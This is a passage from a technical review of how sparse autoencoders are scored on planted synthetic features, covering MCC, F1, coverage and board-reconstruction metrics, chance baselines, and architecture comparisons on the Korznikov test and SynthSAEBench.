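A latent can have the right direction and still fire at the wrong times, because the decoder sets its direction and the encoder determines when it fires. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) therefore applies MCC to the latents' values as well as to the dictionary. For the values, it uses the Pearson correlation between a latent's value and a feature's strength across many samples.

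When MCC is applied to values, it can overstate recovery if the features are correlated. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) tests this by keeping an encoder fixed and changing only the correlation between the true quantities. As the correlation rises, the score of an encoder that mixes the quantities approaches the score of one that separates them perfectly. For example, if a latent's value is the sum of two equally variable strengths with correlation ρ, its correlation with each is √((1 + ρ)/2). This is 0.71 when the features are independent and 0.97 when ρ is 0.9, although the latent is an equal blend in both cases. The version of MCC that Song and colleagues and *SynthSAEBench* use avoids this problem because it compares directions by their cosine, which doesn't depend on how often features fire together.

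*SynthSAEBench* scores firings by treating each latent as a yes-or-no detector for the feature closest to it in direction. The latent detects the feature whenever its value is above zero. Then

precision = correct detections / all detections

recall = correct detections / all firings of the feature

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a feature fires on 100 samples and a latent fires on 80 of those and no others, precision is 1, recall is 0.8 and F1 is 0.89. Accuracy would be a poor measure because features are rare. The least frequent ones in the benchmark have a firing probability of 0.05%, so a latent that never fired would be 99.95% accurate at detecting them, but its recall would be zero.

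The benchmark averages F1 over latents, so it has the same weakness as the average best match per latent. Two copies of the same latent can both score 1 while the autoencoder misses another feature.

F1 also doesn't depend on how strongly a latent fires. In the earlier example of three features in a plane, the two latents that fired have an F1 of 1 and the dictionary has an MCC of 1, although explained variance was only 0.42. An autoencoder with severe shrinkage can therefore score well on recovery, as long as it doesn't shrink weak firings to zero.

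Using zero as the cutoff for activity affects the scores of some architectures more than others. Suppose the ReLU latent from the earlier comparison with JumpReLU has its correct value of 2 on 100 samples and a false value of 0.3 on 300 others. Its precision is 0.25, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.4. A JumpReLU latent with the same direction and a threshold of 0.5 has an F1 of 1. The ReLU latent would mislead a user who treats any activity as a detection, but a user who looks only at strong activations would find the two latents equally good.

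Errors in direction and errors in firing can occur separately, so the scores that measure them can be highest at different settings. Chanin found that MCC and F1 don't always peak at the same L0. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's published results for BatchTopK, lowering L0 from 25 to 20 barely changed MCC (0.757 to 0.753) but raised F1 from 0.73 to 0.82.

### Coverage and board reconstruction

For chess and Othello, Karvonen and colleagues designed two scores that need only the latents' activations and a list of board state properties. The first is coverage, which they calculate as follows:

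1. Turn each latent into a detector that is on when the latent's value exceeds a fraction t of its maximum value in the data.
2. Compute the F1 score of every latent for every property, with t = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9.
3. Take the best F1 score for each property and average over the properties.

In symbols, with G for the set of properties and |G| for their number,

coverage = (1/|G|) Σ_g max_t max_i F1(latent i at threshold t, property g)

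The best threshold was usually 0, 0.1 or 0.2. Trying several thresholds removes most of the penalty for weak false activations. The ReLU latent in the example above would go from an F1 of 0.4 to 1 at t = 0.2.

Like the best cosine per feature, coverage ignores latents that aren't the best match for any property, and it can match one latent to several properties. It also gives a lower score to a property that is split between several latents. Suppose one latent detects a knight on f3 early in the game and another detects it later, and each covers half the cases. Both have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so the property gets an F1 of only 0.67, even though the two latents together detect it perfectly.

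Board reconstruction does give credit for such combinations. Karvonen and colleagues use 1,000 training games to find all the properties that each latent detects with a precision of at least 0.95. Then, on 1,000 separate test games, they predict that a property holds if any of its high-precision latents is on. They compare each predicted board with the real one using F1 and average over positions. Empty squares don't count, so an autoencoder with no high-precision latents scores zero.

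A high score doesn't require any latent to represent a single square. Suppose White's knight is on f3 or e2, White's king is on e1 or g1, and all four combinations are equally common. An autoencoder might have one latent for each combination:

| Latent | Fires when the knight is on | and the king is on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | f3 | e1 |
| 2 | f3 | g1 |
| 3 | e2 | e1 |
| 4 | e2 | g1 |

Whenever latent 1 fires, there is a knight on f3 and a king on e1, so it has perfect precision for both properties. It fires in only half of the positions with a knight on f3, so its recall for that property is 0.5. The other latents have the same precision and recall, and coverage is 0.67. Board reconstruction is perfect, because exactly one latent fires in each position and it identifies both pieces.

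Like the blended latent in the plane, these combinations are sparser than the alternative, because each position activates one latent instead of two. With three pieces that each have two possible squares, there would be eight latents. Recall would fall to 0.25 and coverage to 0.4, while board reconstruction would stay perfect.

The real scores fit this pattern, since the best board reconstruction for chess was 0.85 and the best coverage was only 0.48. Karvonen and colleagues expected such high-precision latents, and give common configurations of pieces as an example. They also warn that other ways of recovering the board from the latents could give qualitatively different results. For instance, a latent with a precision of 0.94 contributes nothing because the cutoff is 0.95.

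### What would chance or a perfect method score?

Scores between 0 and 1 look easy to interpret, but chance is often well above 0 and the practical maximum can be below 1.

When directions are compared, the cosine expected by chance depends on the number of dimensions and the size of the dictionary. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions is 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. The highest cosine between a given direction and m random ones is larger, and in a large space it is slightly below √(2 ln m / n). For the 3,200 latents and 100 dimensions of Korznikov and colleagues, this formula gives 0.40. For a random latent compared with the 16,384 features of *SynthSAEBench* in 768 dimensions, it gives 0.16.

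Korznikov and colleagues also use an upper bound on the probability that at least one of m random directions has a cosine of τ or more with a given feature:

probability ≤ m × exp(−nτ²/2)

In the planted data, with τ = 0.8, the bound is about 4 in 100 billion, so a cosine above 0.8 is extremely unlikely to be due to chance, even if the match is imperfect.

In small toy models, even random latents can score well above zero. Song et al. and O'Neill et al. both ran experiments with 16 features in 8 dimensions. With 16 latents in random directions, the best absolute cosine for each feature would typically be around 0.7, and MCC would be roughly 0.6. In this setting, Song et al. report 0.97 for TopK and 0.63 for a ReLU autoencoder, so the ReLU score is probably close to chance.

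An average can also combine chance matches with real ones. *Research Update: Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Bimodal* compared latents across dictionaries of different sizes and found that the distribution of their best cosines had two peaks, near 0.3 and near 1. The lower group matched the distribution for random vectors. If the average were 0.65, almost no latents would have a cosine near it.

At the other extreme, an oracle autoencoder whose decoder contains the true directions has an MCC of 1, but its encoder must still determine which features fired. O'Neill and colleagues proved that when there are more features than dimensions and two or more can fire together, a linear step followed by a simple nonlinearity can't recover every sparse combination exactly, even when a slower method that solves a separate optimization problem for each input could. The pre-activations are computed linearly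 from the activation, so they can't vary in more dimensions than the activation has.

The theorem is about exact recovery, and detecting when a feature fires is easier. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained logistic regression probes on labels for the 4,096 most frequent features in *SynthSAEBench*, and the probes had a mean F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best autoencoder. A logistic probe, like most of the encoders, is a linear function with a cutoff, so the form of the encoder explains little of the gap. Most of it must come from what unsupervised training finds.

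For the games, Karvonen and colleagues provide a lower and an upper reference point. The lower one is the score of an autoencoder trained on the activations of a network with random weights. Those activations still depend on the moves in the transcript, so the score measures how well an autoencoder can do without any learned representation of the board. The upper one is the score of a set of linear probes.

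| Reference point | Chess coverage | Chess board reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Part of the difference between the games at the lower end may come from how common the properties are. A chess position has at most 32 pieces, so at most 4% of the 768 properties hold at once. In an Othello position with half the board filled, 25% of the 128 properties hold. A detector that is always on has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the property's frequency, so its F1 is about 0.08 at 4% and 0.4 at 25%. A coverage of 0.27 is therefore less impressive in Othello than in chess.

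For chess, the gap between autoencoders and probes is 0.50 for coverage but only 0.13 for board reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues take such gaps as a sign that the autoencoders don't capture all the information in the model. But much of the information that appears missing when measured by coverage seems to be present in the latents, organized differently from the list of properties.

### Are the properties features of the model?

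That difference in organization is a flaw in an autoencoder only if the list of properties reflects how the model represents the board. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are "sensitive to researcher preconceptions". They chose the strategic properties using their knowledge of chess and earlier work on AlphaZero, a chess-playing system. They also found many latents for surface-level facts that aren't on the list, such as the presence of certain tokens.

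The near-perfect linear probes show that the model contains the information, but not that it represents each property as a separate feature, because a probe can combine several directions. If a model had separate features for a knight on f3 and a bishop on f3, a probe could add them and detect "a knight or bishop on f3" just as well. A model could also store a piece's type and colour separately, and a probe for "white knight on f3" could combine the two. Probes could therefore be accurate for different lists of properties, while coverage could change considerably depending on which list the researchers chose.

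Interventions such as the piece-erasing experiment are stronger evidence, but they don't show how finely the model divides the board either, because erasing a piece may change several features at once.

Coverage scores every architecture against the same list, so a comparison can be fair even if the absolute scores are too low, as long as errors in the list affect all architectures about equally. The comparison is unfair if the model uses configurations, and one architecture tends to learn single squares while another tends to learn configurations. The first would then have higher coverage even though the second was closer to what the model uses.

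## Which architectures recover planted features that fire independently?

In the simplest planted data, each feature fires independently of the others. TopK recovers these features well, but in the largest experiment BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders recovered almost none of them. Recovery should be easy here because two features rarely fire together, so an autoencoder gains little by blending them.

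### Small toy models

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge at Conjecture got encouraging early results from ReLU autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty, weighted by λ, on planted data with twice as many features as dimensions. The decoder directions matched the features closely when λ was between roughly 0.03 and 0.3, although the researchers had thought the autoencoders might reconstruct the data without finding the features. Wider autoencoders needed a larger λ. When λ was too low, reconstruction was good but recovery was poor. This isn't evidence against the frontier, because a weaker penalty also lets more latents fire, and with enough active latents almost any set of directions can reconstruct the data.

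Sharkey and his coauthors planted features whose firing was correlated, and made some much more frequent than others, to imitate real networks. A ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty still recovered them.

Song and colleagues ran the simpler comparison mentioned earlier, in which TopK reached an MCC of 0.97 and ReLU with L1 scored close to chance. Each of their 50,000 samples combined three of 16 features, chosen at random, with strengths drawn from a normal distribution. The autoencoders had 16 latents, and TopK used k = 3. They compared only these two architectures on planted data. They also trained gated, p-annealed, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders, but only on language model activations, where they could check whether repeated runs agreed but not whether the latents were right.

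The two studies disagree about ReLU, although both planted two features per dimension. One plausible reason is that firing strengths were never negative in the Conjecture data, whereas about half were negative in Song and colleagues' data. ReLU would have needed two latents per feature to represent both signs, and it had only one. Song and colleagues' theoretical argument for TopK assumes an encoder that selects latents by absolute size and keeps their signs. If their trained TopK autoencoders also worked this way, they had an advantage over ReLU that was unrelated to how they enforce sparsity.

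That argument relies on a theorem about when a dictionary is unique. A dictionary meets the spark condition if no two different combinations of at most k of its directions produce the same activation. If the data contain enough different combinations, any two dictionaries that meet this condition and reconstruct the data perfectly with k active latents are identical, apart from the order and scale of their directions. TopK fits the theorem's assumptions well because it fixes k in advance and trains only for reconstruction.

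For N features, the theorem requires k × C(N, k)² samples, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from N. With 16 features and k = 3, that is 3 × 560², or 940,800, far more than the 50,000 samples in the experiment. The score of 0.97 suggests that fewer samples may be enough in practice. But the theorem also assumes perfect reconstruction, which can't be achieved in harder settings.

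### A test with 3,200 features

Korznikov and colleagues argued that earlier toy models were too easy because they had only about two features per dimension, while autoencoders for language models often have 32 or more latents per dimension. They therefore planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. Each activation is

a = Σ_i b_i c_i d_i

where the directions d_i are random, b_i is 1 if feature i fires and 0 otherwise, and the strength c_i comes from a log-normal distribution centred near 1. Each feature fires independently with its own probability. They tried two versions:

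- Equal rates: every feature fires on 0.625% of samples.
- Long-tailed rates: the firing probability ranges from about 3 in a million to 6.3%, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.

In both versions, about 20 features fire per sample. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, both matching the data. Matching the L0 removes one known cause of failure, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that an L0 below the true value makes autoencoders mix correlated features.

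The table shows how many features had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their closest latent.

| Architecture | Recovered, equal rates | Recovered, long-tailed rates |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 297 of 3,200 (9%) |
| JumpReLU | 3 of 3,200 | 225 of 3,200 (7%) |
| Matryoshka | 0.03%, or about 1 of 3,200 | 7–9% |

BatchTopK and JumpReLU both had an explained variance of about 0.67 with equal firing rates and about 0.71 with long-tailed rates. On the long-tailed data, BatchTopK recovered about a third more features than JumpReLU at the same explained variance.

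The February 2026 version of the paper reported TopK's success only in an appendix, and its abstract stated without qualification that sparse autoencoders recover 9% of true features. The ICML abstract by Korznikov and colleagues instead limits the failure to three of four architectures. This narrower claim fits the results better, because TopK recovered nearly all the features. BatchTopK recovered three, although it differs from TopK only in how it applies the limit on active features.

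### How firing frequency affects recovery

On the long-tailed data, the autoencoders recovered almost exclusively the most frequent features. Counting features makes this look worse than it is, because the frequent ones account for most of the firings. Suppose that each autoencoder recovered exactly the most frequent features, up to the number it found. The rates that Korznikov and colleagues chose then imply the following:

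| Architecture | Rarest feature recovered fires on | Share of all firings covered |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 1 in 1,100 samples | 99% |
| BatchTopK | 1 in 40 samples | 60% |
| JumpReLU | 1 in 32 samples | 50% |

TopK missed more than half of the features, but the ones it missed account for only about 1% of firings. BatchTopK and JumpReLU did much worse because they also missed features that fire fairly often.

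Rare features are hard to recover because the training loss averages squared error over samples, so a feature's contribution depends on how often it fires. The most frequent features in this data fire about 20,000 times as often as the rarest. A latent that perfectly represents one of the rarest would improve reconstruction on only about three samples in a million, so it can usually reduce the loss more by improving the reconstruction of common features. The autoencoder also has very few examples of the rarest features to learn from.

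Korznikov and colleagues report that Matryoshka autoencoders recovered slightly more medium-frequency features than BatchTopK and JumpReLU did, but missed some of the most frequent ones.

Song and colleagues studied feature frequency when latents are scarce. They planted 800 features in 20 dimensions, divided them into ten groups of 80, and trained TopK autoencoders with only 80 latents. For each sample, they picked one group and then eight features from it, so features in different groups never fired together. The most common group was ten times as likely to be picked as the least common.

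The number of latents matched to a group grew faster than the group's frequency and, in this setting, was roughly proportional to the group's probability raised to the power 1.34. According to this formula, the most common group gets about 36 of the 80 latents and the least common gets fewer than two, a ratio of 22 to 1. Features in common groups also had better matches.

These numbers are rough because even random directions match features well in so few dimensions. When all 800 features were equally common, the autoencoders had an MCC of 0.74. In 20 dimensions, 80 random directions would score about 0.67 against 800 features, so most of the 0.74 could come from chance.

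However, autoencoders can miss rare features even without a shortage of latents. Those of Korznikov and colleagues had enough latents for every feature and still missed most of the rare ones. Differences in frequency also can't explain the failures when all features fired at the same rate, about 6,250 times per million samples.

### How good is an explained variance of 0.67?

Korznikov and colleagues describe 0.67 as reasonably good reconstruction, but a rough calculation suggests it is close to what random directions can achieve on this data.

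Take 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and select the 20 that are closest to a given activation. Their cosine similarities with the activation are about 0.28. Weight each direction by its cosine and add them up. For an activation of length 1, the parts that point along it add up to 20 × 0.28², or about 1.57. The parts at right angles to it point in random directions and mostly cancel, leaving a squared length of about 1.45. After rescaling, the sum explains this share of the variance:

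1.57² / (1.57² + 1.45) ≈ 0.63

A TopK autoencoder could do this without learning any directions, by using a random decoder and a scaled copy of that decoder as its encoder. BatchTopK and JumpReLU therefore gained only about 0.04 over a random dictionary.

The same approach gives an estimate for the correct dictionary, if we assume that each encoder row points along its feature. When a feature fires, its pre-activation is about 1 plus interference from the other active features, which has a standard deviation of about 0.48. When it doesn't fire, its pre-activation is just the interference. But there are 3,180 silent features and only 20 active ones, so many silent features have large pre-activations by chance, and only about 7 of the 20 largest belong to features that fired.

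The 13 false detections still help with reconstruction because their directions happen to point roughly towards the activation. The explained variance is about 0.71, only a little better than with the random dictionary, even though every direction is correct.

TopK's success is also limited to recovering the features' directions, because Korznikov and colleagues didn't score how well it detected when each feature fired. By this estimate, a TopK autoencoder with nearly perfect directions would still detect firings with a precision and recall of only about one third. A linear encoder can't do much better here, because the random directions are spread almost evenly and leave little structure for it to use.

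Interference makes this problem unusually hard. It grows with the number of active features per dimension, which is 0.2 here and about 0.044 in *SynthSAEBench*. The results may therefore make BatchTopK and JumpReLU look worse than they would with less interference and the same total number of features per dimension.

### Why did TopK succeed?

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active latents per input leaves less room for alternative solutions, and that its simpler activation mechanism may be more stable in this setting.

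TopK won even though the data didn't suit its limit. The number of active features varies between samples, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, and only about one sample in eleven has exactly 20. BatchTopK and JumpReLU should have had a small advantage because, unlike TopK, they can adapt to this variation.

BatchTopK can use 20 latents on every input, as TopK does, or use more on some inputs and fewer on others. This flexibility could hurt recovery in two ways. Incorrect dictionaries might reconstruct the inputs better than the correct one, in which case the problem would be the training objective. Or they might reconstruct the inputs worse, but training might still converge to one of them.

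The estimates above favour the second possibility. With the correct dictionary, a TopK encoder should explain about 0.71 of the variance, and BatchTopK should do at least about as well. Yet BatchTopK reached only 0.67. If the estimate is right, training missed a solution that scores better on BatchTopK's own objective. The gap is small and the calculation is approximate, so this evidence is only suggestive.

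Two experiments could help explain the failure. The first would start a BatchTopK autoencoder from the planted directions and continue training. If it stays there with a lower loss than the original run, the original failure was one of optimisation. If it drifts away while its loss falls, the objective favours the wrong directions. The second would gradually increase the number of inputs that share a limit, starting from one, where BatchTopK is the same as TopK, to find where recovery fails.

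### Could longer or better training fix the failures?

Some evidence suggests that reconstruction can level off long before the directions are right. Korznikov and colleagues trained a JumpReLU autoencoder on the language model Gemma 2 2B. After 5% of the training steps, explained variance had reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, but most decoder directions were still close to their random starting positions. The autoencoder had achieved most of its reconstruction with small adjustments to random directions, much as the estimate for planted data would suggest.

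Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, found a similar delay in TopK autoencoders trained on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but dictionaries from different random starting points kept growing more similar for more than 1,000 epochs, so stopping when reconstruction levelled off would have been far too early. Their similarity reached 0.73, compared with about 0.30 for random dictionaries. Two runs that had both found the true features would have to agree, but agreement doesn't prove that they found them.

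It's hard to tell whether this happened in the planted-data experiment. Korznikov and colleagues give the optimizer, learning rate and amount of training data for their language model autoencoders, but not the training length, learning rate or number of random starting points for the ones trained on synthetic data. Without repeated runs, it's unclear how much the counts would vary, although a gap between 3 and nearly 3,200 features is unlikely to be noise. Their code is public, so other researchers can check.

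If all four architectures had the same training budget, too little training can't be the whole explanation, because that budget was enough for TopK. But a budget or learning rate that suits one architecture may not suit another. JumpReLU also has a bandwidth to tune, and a value that works on language models may not work on planted data. BatchTopK has no bandwidth, so its failure is harder to attribute to poor tuning.

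Korznikov and colleagues regard TopK's success as an artifact of the simplified data. As evidence, they point out that on a language model, TopK autoencoders with frozen random parts score nearly as well as fully trained ones. But they also argue that such scores can't distinguish learned features from random directions, so the near-tie doesn't show whether TopK finds features in the language model.

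### What independence leaves out

When features fire independently, one feature's presence gives no information about another. In the equal-rates data, if one feature fires, any other given feature fires with it 0.625% of the time, so a latent that blends the two would be correct in about one of every 160 firings. In a language model, by contrast, "Canada" nearly always comes with "country" and "North America", so a blend could be correct most of the time. Data with independent features therefore can't show how well an architecture resists this kind of blending, and TopK's 99.9% is little evidence that it does.

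Korznikov and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt their argument that a more realistic setting would only make recovery harder. With long-tailed firing rates, which are more realistic than equal ones, recovery fell from 99.9% to 43% for TopK but rose from almost nothing to 7–9% for three other architectures. Correlations between features, which they acknowledge leaving out, might also change the ranking. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso obtained a different ranking in *SynthSAEBench*, where features are correlated and nested.

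## What changes when planted features are correlated, nested and too many to fit?

Matryoshka autoencoders recovered features best on *SynthSAEBench*, where features are correlated, nested and four times as numerous as the latents. They had recovered almost none when features were independent. The change in data can't be the only reason, because when Korznikov and colleagues ran their own autoencoders on *SynthSAEBench*, TopK again came first and Matryoshka last. Differences in width, tuning or training probably matter at least as much.

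### How the benchmark makes an activation

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso fixed one standard configuration, SynthSAEBench-16k, so that different groups can compare results directly. It has 16,384 feature directions in 768 dimensions. The directions start out random, and a short optimization then reduces their overlap. The generator makes each activation in five steps:

1. Draw a random number for each feature from a standard normal distribution, with some correlation between the numbers for different features.
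2. Switch on each feature whose number exceeds its threshold, Φ⁻¹(1 − p), where p is the feature's firing probability and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a probability of 1%, the threshold is 2.33.
3. Switch off every feature whose parent is off. If several children of the same parent are on, keep one at random.
4. Draw a strength for each remaining feature. The average strength falls from 5 for the most frequent features to 4 for the rarest. A child's strength is then scaled up or down with its parent's.
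5. Multiply each direction by its strength, add the results, and add a small constant vector.

The firing probabilities range from 40% down to 0.05% and follow a Zipfian distribution, in which a few features are common and most are rare. On average, 34 features fire per sample. According to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, about 25 of those are among the 4,096 most frequent features.

The parents and children form 128 trees. Each parent has four children, and there are three levels below the root, so each tree has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 features, for 10,880 in total. The other 5,504 features belong to no tree. The trees imitate concepts such as "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever", where the specific concept never occurs without the general one. Siblings never occur together because an animal can't be both a dog and a bird.

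These rules would make children fire too rarely, so the generator raises their probabilities in step 2. Suppose a parent fires on 10% of samples and each of its four children should fire on 2%. Each child then has to fire on 20% of the samples in which its parent fires. The generator switches it on in 32% of those samples, because some of its firings are removed when the random choice picks a sibling instead. After that choice, each child fires on 1.97% of all samples, close to the target.

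The correlations from step 1 are much weaker than the dependence between parent and child, where the parent always fires when the child does. By the generator's formula, the random numbers for two features typically have a correlation of about 0.05, positive or negative. If two features outside the trees each fire on 0.5% of samples, a correlation of 0.05 raises the chance that one fires when the other does from 0.5% to about 0.75%.

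### Reconstruction and recovery rank the architectures differently

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five architectures with 4,096 latents each: ReLU with L1, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and matching pursuit. They trained each autoencoder on 200 million samples. They varied L0 from 15 to 45 and trained five autoencoders from different random starting points at each setting.

The table gives their published averages at two values of L0, ordered by explained variance. The standard deviation between runs was below 0.005 for every score shown.

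| Architecture | Explained variance, L0 = 25 | MCC, L0 = 25 | F1, L0 = 25 | Explained variance, L0 = 20 | MCC, L0 = 20 | F1, L0 = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pursuit | 0.835 | 0.693 | 0.446 | 0.827 | 0.675 | 0.444 |
| JumpReLU | 0.795 | 0.753 | 0.732 | 0.791 | 0.743 | 0.824 |
| BatchTopK | 0.792 | 0.757 | 0.732 | 0.789 | 0.753 | 0.818 |
| Matryoshka | 0.779 | 0.793 | 0.879 | 0.770 | 0.746 | 0.860 |
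| ReLU with L1 | 0.765 | 0.604 | 0.556 | 0.750 | 0.583 | 0.578 |

At an L0 of 25, the first four architectures are in the opposite order on MCC. Anyone choosing among them by reconstruction would pick matching pursuit, which has the worst directions of the four. ReLU with L1 is the exception, with the lowest explained variance and the lowest MCC of all five.

Matryoshka's explained variance is only 0.013 below BatchTopK's, while its F1 is 0.15 higher. Its lead in MCC disappears at an L0 of 20, where BatchTopK is slightly ahead. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute Matryoshka's decline at low L0 to dead latents, which they take as a sign that training settled into a poor solution. These latents do fire occasionally, but so rarely that the training procedure counts them as dead.

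JumpReLU and BatchTopK are nearly tied. JumpReLU reconstructs slightly better at both values of L0, and BatchTopK has a slightly higher MCC. The differences are larger than the variation between runs but too small to matter much in practice.

An autoencoder with a correct dictionary of the 4,096 most frequent features would still miss about nine firings per sample, even if it detected each of those features perfectly, because the other 12,288 features have no latents. A rough calculation from the published firing rates and strengths puts its explained variance at about 0.77. JumpReLU, BatchTopK and especially matching pursuit all score higher, so some of their latents must represent something besides their own feature. ReLU with L1 explains almost the same variance as the correct dictionary, but its MCC is only 0.60.

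### Precision, recall and L0

No architecture came close to perfect detection at any L0. Even Matryoshka's best F1, about 0.88, was well below the supervised probes' 0.974. The comparison slightly favours the probes, because the researchers chose each probe's threshold to maximise F1 on validation data, while every latent has a fixed cutoff of zero.

Raising L0 increased recall and reduced precision. This happens because only about 25 detections per sample can be correct, even if each latent tracks a different one of the 4,096 most frequent features. An autoencoder with an L0 of 45 makes at least 20 false detections per sample, which limits its overall precision to about 0.56. An autoencoder with an L0 of 15 misses at least 10 firings per sample, which limits its overall recall to 0.60. The benchmark averages over latents instead of pooling all detections, so these aren't exact limits on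 its scores, but they show that a wrong L0 causes errors even with a correct dictionary.

BatchTopK and JumpReLU had a much higher F1 at an L0 of 20 than at 25, which should be the best L0 by this reasoning. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute this to feature absorption, in which the latent for "dog" also represents "animal" and the latent for "animal" does not activate when a dog is present. The autoencoder then needs fewer active latents than there are active features, and forcing it to use 25 may add false detections. Matryoshka had a higher F1 at 25 than at 20, as expected if it absorbs less.

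BatchTopK's F1 is 0.15 below Matryoshka's at an L0 of 25 but only 0.04 below at an L0 of 20. Tuning L0 separately for each architecture would therefore show a much smaller advantage for Matryoshka than comparing them at the true L0.

### Matching pursuit and overlapping features

Matching pursuit had the best reconstruction but the worst F1. To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept the number of features fixed and varied the number of dimensions, originally 768, between 256 and 1,536. The same features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions.

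For N random directions in D dimensions, the probability that a given direction's nearest neighbour has an absolute cosine of at most x is

F(x²)^(N−1)

where F is the cumulative distribution of the squared cosine between two random directions, a Beta distribution with parameters ½ and (D − 1)/2. The average overlap, measured by this cosine, is about 0.26 in 256 dimensions, 0.15 in 768 and 0.11 in 1,536. The paper also offers the shorthand √(ln N / D), but this is about a quarter too low. For the standard configuration it gives 0.11 instead of 0.15.

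As overlap increased, explained variance rose for matching pursuit and fell for every other architecture. Matching pursuit reconstructed the activations better by using its latents less accurately, so its MCC and F1 fell.

Its step-by-step selection may explain how. Even if the remainder of the activation is unrelated to any latent's feature, one of the 4,096 directions will point roughly towards it by chance. The best of 4,096 random directions would remove about 1.7% of a random remainder's squared length in 768 dimensions and about 5% in 256. More overlap therefore makes chance matches more useful, and training can adapt the dictionary to exploit them further. A linear encoder computes all its pre-activations at once, so it can't select latents to fit what the others have left over.

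Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that more expressive encoders can easily overfit to this kind of noise, which may explain why simple linear encoders are so hard to beat. The experiment supports this only for matching pursuit, and later work on the same benchmark suggests that some more expressive encoders don't have this problem.

*Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, a post by one of the benchmark's developers, describes that work. An agent based on Claude, Anthropic's language model, repeatedly modified a Matryoshka autoencoder and tested the result, raising F1 from 0.88 to 0.97 and MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. One change that helped was a more flexible encoder adapted from LISTA, a 2010 method that makes a first estimate of the latents' values and then refines it over a few more steps. Making the encoder even more flexible, by using more than three steps or learning separate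 weights for each step, increased explained variance but made the latents track the planted features less well, as in matching pursuit.

Bussmann, the lead author of the BatchTopK paper, reported an F1 of 0.989 with a different refinement. After encoding, it measures how much each active latent adds to the reconstruction, given the others, and zeroes those that add little. This removed about a third of the active latents. The step doesn't change the dictionary, so to the extent that it accounts for the gain, the earlier errors were false detections by the encoder, not wrong directions in the dictionary. The F1 is also higher than the logistic probes' 0.974, so that score isn't an upper limit for methods that take the other latents into account.

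MCC has a ceiling below 1 in this setting. The post describes training a decoder with 4,096 latents on the true firing strengths, so that the encoder was effectively perfect, but the decoder's MCC was only about 0.87. Squared error is lower when a latent's direction leans towards features that have no latent of their own but often fire with it, so the decoder moves away from the correct directions even with perfect detection. Matryoshka's 0.79 is about 0.08 below this ceiling.

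All these high scores come from repeated attempts to improve results on one synthetic model. The post's author suspects the changes fit this model too closely, and tests on language models have been inconclusive. With the step size that worked on the benchmark, the LISTA encoder seemed to fail on language models.

### What happened when other properties varied

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied the correlations, firing rates, firing strengths and tree depth, and retrained all five architectures each time. Matryoshka generally still did best on recovery, and matching pursuit generally still did best on reconstruction, but some of these tests covered a narrower range than they may appear to.

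Stronger correlations between planted features raised explained variance for every architecture except Matryoshka, whose results the researchers attribute to dead latents. F1 fell slightly, and MCC showed no clear trend. This fits earlier findings that autoencoders can improve reconstruction by blending features that fire together.

The effects were small, but the correlations were also small. The researchers increased the correlation setting from 0 to 0.25 (the standard value is 0.1). The generator scales down all correlations if any feature would share more than 99% of its variance with others. With 16,384 features, this scaling should start at a setting of about 0.13. Above that, the typical correlation would stay at about 0.08, so the test provides little evidence about strongly correlated features outside the trees.

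They also varied the rank of the correlation matrix, which controls how many independent patterns the correlations contain, from 1 to 100. This had almost no effect, which is unsurprising because typical correlations were below 0.06 throughout.

**Firing rates.** Reducing all the firing probabilities, and the autoencoders' L0 in proportion, left the overall pattern unchanged.

In the standard configuration, the standard deviation of a feature's firing strength is usually about 0.5. Raising it to as high as 10 increased MCC for every architecture but reduced F1. A wide spread produces some very strong firings, which make a feature's direction easier to find, and many weak ones, which are hard to tell apart from interference.

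Part of the fall in F1 may come from the scoring. The generator replaces negative strengths with zero. With an average strength of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 10, about a third of firings would have zero strength. Under the paper's definition, these still count as firings, even though they add nothing to the activation. If the code follows that definition, a detector could find them only by guessing.

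When strengths varied this much, ReLU with L1 had the best MCC of the five architectures, though it had the worst in the standard configuration. The researchers say they don't know why. One untested possibility is that strong firings, which shrinkage distorts least, dominate the training of the directions. The result still shows that an architecture's rank for recovery can depend on a property that nobody knows how to set realistically.

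The last test used deeper, narrower trees, with six levels below the root instead of three and two children per parent instead of four. Matryoshka again had the best MCC and F1, matching pursuit had the best reconstruction, and ReLU with L1 did poorly on every measure.

None of these tests removed the trees altogether, so they don't show whether Matryoshka's advantage depends on them. Both the standard and the deeper configuration have 128 root features, and the Matryoshka autoencoder's first group also happens to contain 128 latents. That group would naturally learn the root features, so Matryoshka's advantage might be smaller if the numbers didn't match.

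### Architectures missing from the comparison

The main comparison doesn't include gated, p-annealed or plain TopK autoencoders. A later study by Chanin trained the same five architectures, so it doesn't include gated or p-annealed autoencoders either.

The JumpReLU results give some indication of how a gated autoencoder might do, since the two encoders are closely related, as the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes. But the two encoders learn their thresholds differently, which could affect which features they find.

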